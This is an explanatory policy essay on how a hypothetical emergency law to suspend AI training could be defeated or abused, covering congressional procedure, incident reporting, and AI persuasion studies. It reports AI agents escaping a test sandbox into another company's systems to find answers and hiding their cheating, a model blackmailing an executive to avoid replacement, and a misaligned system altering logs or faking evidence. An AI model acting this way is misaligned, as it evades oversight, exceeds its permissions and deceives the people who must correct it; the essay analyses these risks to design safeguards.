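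Only one of these proposals includes an expedited vote, and that vote is on chip exports. The *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the Commerce Department to notify two committees at least 30 days before licensing exports of advanced AI chips to China and several other countries. Congress could block the sale by joint resolution. The Senate would use the expedited procedure that already applies to arms sales, but a House committee could stop the resolution by not reporting it, as it can under the arms sales law.

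In *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, Khawam (2026) counts about 300 resolutions against arms sales under that law, none of which blocked a sale. Khawam thinks Congress has most of its influence earlier, when the State Department informally consults committee leaders and usually waits if one of them objects. An AI emergency with a ten-day deadline would leave little time for such bargaining.

The chip bill may soon become law. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got it into the Senate's version of the annual defense bill in July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding it to the final version (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the measure needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell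 Chip Sales to China* (2026). Negotiators had not yet released the final text, so it was unclear whether it would include the expedited vote.

The European Union also leaves emergency decisions to officials. If a general-purpose model poses a serious risk, the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to have it restricted or withdrawn from the market without a vote in the European Parliament.

### What could start the ten days?

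The expert body in the invented law needs facts before it can certify a danger, and companies hold most of them. California already requires companies to report some of these facts. Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, developers of the largest models must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must alert the authorities within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

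Most of the incidents covered by the California law involve harm that has already happened, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This type of incident is closer to what an emergency law would need, because Congress would want to act before anyone was hurt.

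The deadlines are a poor fit, however. Fifteen days is longer than Congress would be given to vote, and a company that expected its report to lead to a suspension could use that time to prepare its case before the expert body or any member of Congress knew about the incident.

Excluding tests can also leave out serious incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model had broken out of an isolated test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test's answers. Lieu and Moran cited this as a reason for the Kill Switch Act, but Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* points out that the bill apparently would not cover the incident, because it excludes structured testing. An emergency law about training would need a different exclusion. It could ignore bad behavior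 that stayed inside a test and count anything that affected computers or people outside it.

None of these definitions was written with manipulated legislators in mind. The Kill Switch Act covers a system that hides its actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill covers one that deceives its designers or operators. A system that wrote to senators to protect itself might count under the Kill Switch Act as pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. But if a company told its system to send letters from invented constituents, the letters by themselves would not be an incident, because the system would be doing what the company intended.

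Congress would also have to choose who issues the certificate. One candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that already works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A draft federal law would establish it by statute and give it $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. The center has relevant experience, but the commerce secretary answers to the president, so a president who opposed a suspension could probably stop the center from certifying anything.

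### How far can AI move public opinion?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain. Participants talked with one of 19 AI models that tried to persuade them about a political issue, and the researchers compared their opinions with a control group's on a 100-point scale. The most persuasive setup moved opinions by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points among people who had disagreed at the start. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained in the conversations the researchers followed up.

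The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Tailoring the argument to each person added less than a point. Methods that made a model more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate, and in the most persuasive setup, nearly a third of its factual claims were wrong.

Lin and colleagues (2025) tested AI conversations about candidates in *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues*, published in Nature. About 2,300 Americans took part before the 2024 election. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward Trump. In experiments with about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles, the models moved opposing voters by around 10 points. The effect may have been smaller in the US because voters there had probably already heard more about their candidates.

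AI can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with a model that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later.

These numbers measure how far opinions moved, not how many people changed sides. For example, a 16-point drop on a 100-point scale would move a supporter of the emergency vote from 80 to 64, which is still in favor. Only supporters who started below 66 would cross the midpoint.

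The effects in politics could be smaller than in the experiments, because participants agreed to take part and heard only one side during the conversation. They could also be larger, because each conversation lasted only minutes, while a real campaign could last months, and the researchers used models that are now well behind the best ones.

### What moves legislators

Unlike the people in these experiments, members of Congress have staff, hear from both sides, and can lose votes if they publicly change position. The evidence about them is older and less direct.

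*The Potential Impact of Emerging Technologies on Democratic Representation* (Kreps and Kriner, 2023) describes a 2020 experiment in which over 7,000 state legislators received more than 30,000 emails. Students wrote some of the emails and GPT-3 wrote the rest. The reply rate for GPT-3's emails was less than two percentage points lower than for the students'. Even this early language model could usually pass as a constituent, although a reply doesn't show that the message influenced anyone.

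Messages from constituents can change votes. For *Call Your Legislator* (2015), Bergan and Cole randomly chose which Michigan legislators would get phone calls from constituents who supported an anti-bullying bill. The calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill. The study covered only one state bill, and many legislators probably had no firm position on it, so a vote on suspending AI training might be much harder to influence.

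People were faking messages from constituents before they had modern AI to help. The New York attorney general found in *Fake Comments* (2021) that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments sent to a federal agency about internet regulation in 2017 were fake. One college student submitted 7.7 million of them under invented names. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced another 8.5 million, many in the names of real people who had not agreed, along with half a million letters to Congress.

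Staff are supposed to help members judge such messages, but they make mistakes too. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2019) found in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* that senior congressional aides often badly misjudged what their constituents thought. An aide who is already unsure what the district thinks would have trouble recognizing that four thousand letters do not represent it.

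Political donors can get access to officials that other people cannot. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports an experiment in which a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. When the group said the attendees were donors, senior officials were three to four times as likely to meet them. AI companies and their investors have money to spend on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI rules, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, and Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that supports regulation.

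The chip bill's history suggests that influencing a few leaders may be more effective than running a covert campaign aimed at many members. In January 2026, days before the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted on the bill, about a dozen conservative influencers attacked it within two days. They used the same phrases, and two of their posts contained the same typo. Several had ties to a firm that had previously organized undisclosed paid campaigns, but nobody has established who was behind this one, and the chipmaker Nvidia has not confirmed any connection. The committee still approved the bill 42 to 2.

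An earlier bill, the GAIN AI Act, would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to China. It passed the Senate as part of a defense bill, but negotiators left it out of the final text after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it, as Khawam recounts. Opponents did not have to win a public vote. Most of that lobbying was open, so it was not manipulation in the sense used here, but someone who wanted to deceive or threaten people could block a bill the same way.

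### When an AI system acts for itself

In all of these cases, people used technology or money for their own purposes. A misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might try to stop a suspension because the suspension would interfere with those goals.

AI agents have already shown some of the behavior that manipulating a majority would require. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents took part in the Hugging Face incident and tried to hide their cheating while acknowledging to each other that they were breaking their instructions. They were trying to complete a test and had no political aim.

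Lynch and colleagues (2025) tested a form of covert pressure in *Agentic Misalignment*, a study for Anthropic. They gave models access to the email of a fictional company, where each model could learn that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In one version, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs. The researchers had designed the story so that blackmail was an obvious way to avoid being replaced, and these models are now old. The experiment shows that a model can threaten blackmail without being told to, but not how often one would do so in real life.

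The distinction matters for the emergency law because the two threats leave different evidence. A company's campaign involves payments, contracts and employees who might talk to a reporter. A system acting alone might leave only computer logs, which it might be able to alter. Such a system could also influence members through tools they already trust. In 2025, the House began giving its staff Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant. If members' offices used the same model to summarize their mail and explain the expert body's certificate, a fault in that model could mislead many offices at once.

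### The ten days, step by step

Suppose the expert body has seven members and needs four votes to issue a certificate. Day 1, when it does so, is a Monday.

Opponents could have won before then. The president might have left four seats empty, so the body could not act. Four members might have decided that a real danger was harmless, perhaps because a company gave them altered test results. The new House might have dropped the voting procedure when it adopted its rules in January, with no certificate pending and little public attention.

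If the body issues the certificate, opponents will probably question it first. They might claim that the test was unreliable or that a member of the body has ties to a rival company. A company could ask a federal judge to block the certificate, and a temporary order lasting two weeks would outlast the deadline. Enough doubt may give hesitant legislators a reason to cancel the vote, even if opponents cannot prove that there is no danger.

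On day 2 the House Rules Committee could write a special rule switching off the vote, and on day 3 the House could adopt it by majority, as it did with the tariff votes. If opponents had to persuade 83 members one at a time, the AI experiments give little reason to expect that a few conversations would be enough. But if the Speaker were among those deceived, many members might follow the party's leaders without being deceived themselves.

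The Senate might start work on day 4. A majority there could remove the fast track by sustaining a point of order against the certificate, as it did with the Venezuela resolution.

If both chambers keep the vote, they must hold it by day 10, but either chamber can still reject the suspension. If one does, the procedure has worked even if the members who voted no had been deceived, because their votes count the same as everyone else's.

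The president then has until day 22, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the resolution. If Congress has adjourned and the president cannot return the resolution, it fails unless the president signs it, and Congress cannot override.

| Where the procedure fails | Who can cause it |
|---|---|
| The expert body has no quorum | The president |
| The expert body misses a real danger | Four of its seven members |
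| A court blocks the certificate | One judge, at least for a time |
| The House switches off the vote | A House majority, usually with its leaders |
| The Senate rules the measure ineligible | A Senate majority |
| Congress votes no | A majority of either chamber |
| The president vetoes the suspension | The president, with more than a third of either chamber |

A manipulator would therefore have little reason to start with the majority. The president could stop the process alone before it began, or could make a veto stand with help from only four of the law's Senate supporters.

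### A false emergency

Manipulation could also work in favor of a suspension. A company that was behind a rival might want the rival's training stopped. A foreign government might want to slow American AI development while its own continued. People who sincerely feared AI might exaggerate a result because they thought doing so would save lives, and a misaligned system might fake evidence against a competing one.

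Congress has voted quickly on a false report before. On August 4, 1964, American officials reported that North Vietnamese boats had attacked two US destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin, two days after a real attack. On August 7 Congress authorized President Lyndon Johnson to use force in Southeast Asia, by votes of 416 to 0 in the House and 88 to 2 in the Senate. A historian at the National Security Agency later concluded from the agency's own records that the second attack had not happened. Congress did not repeal the authorization until January 1971.

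Nearly all the members who voted yes relied on the same report, so one mistake misled almost all of them. The AI certificate would have the same weakness. A suspension needs majorities in both chambers and the president's signature, but these approvals may protect less against a false emergency than they seem to. Everyone involved might trust the expert body, and the body might depend on records from one company. Someone who altered those records might not have to persuade anyone else.

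Even an honest body could issue mostly false certificates if real emergencies were rare. Suppose it investigates 1,000 warnings, of which 50 are real, and its test confirms 90% of the real ones and 10% of the false ones. It would issue 45 correct certificates and 95 false ones, so about two-thirds would be wrong.

A second, independent test of equal accuracy would confirm about 40 of the 45 real emergencies and about 10 of the 95 false ones, so four out of five certificates would be right. However, requiring both tests would miss four or five more real emergencies. The figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever false warnings greatly outnumber real ones. The benefit disappears if both tests use the same altered records.

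Ten days is enough time to repeat some tests and check a company's logs, but probably not to find a skilled forgery, and members would feel pressure to vote before the checks were finished. Because the suspension lasts only 90 days, a false emergency would do much less harm than the Tonkin resolution did. It could still cost companies a lot of money and give foreign rivals time to catch up, and it would make members less likely to believe the next certificate.

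### Which protections would help?

The expert body needs the most attention in guarding against pressure on a few people. Members could stay in office until their successors arrived, so a president could not empty the body by waiting for their terms to end. Two teams could test the system separately, using records they had collected themselves. The Kill Switch Act would require a company to preserve its model and operating records after a shutdown order, and an emergency law could require this as soon as an investigation began. These measures would make the body less likely to miss a danger or issue a false certificate, but they would not help if most of its members were corrupt.

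The president's power is harder to deal with, because only an automatic suspension avoids the need for a signature. Making all 90 days automatic would let a false certificate stop training for too long. Congress could instead make the first ten days automatic and require approval for the other 80. A false certificate would then stop training for only ten days, unless Congress was fooled as well. A president or a House majority that opposed a justified suspension could still end it on day 10, but investigators would have had ten days to examine the system while training was stopped. This seems a reasonable compromise if the danger would become clear quickly, but it would achieve little if the evidence took months to gather.

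Simple checks could do a lot to counter an attempt to mislead dozens of members. Suppose a senator receives four thousand letters, and three-quarters of them come from people who do not exist. If the staff choose ten letters at random and try to phone the writers, the chance that all ten are real is about one in a million. Some real people won't answer, so the staff would need to make more calls, but they could discover a crude forgery in an afternoon. Members could also question the people who ran the tests, together with an outside critic, instead of relying on a summary from an AI system or a lobbyist.

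These checks would catch invented people and altered records, but they would do less against a misleading argument made from true facts, or a donor's private threat that the senator decided not to mention.

None of them would work against a campaign that had years to change what the public believed. Voters could elect a House majority that sincerely thought the emergency law was a mistake, and its members could drop the voting procedure on their first day. Investigators might later prove that much of what those voters had heard was false, but the members would keep their seats until the next election.
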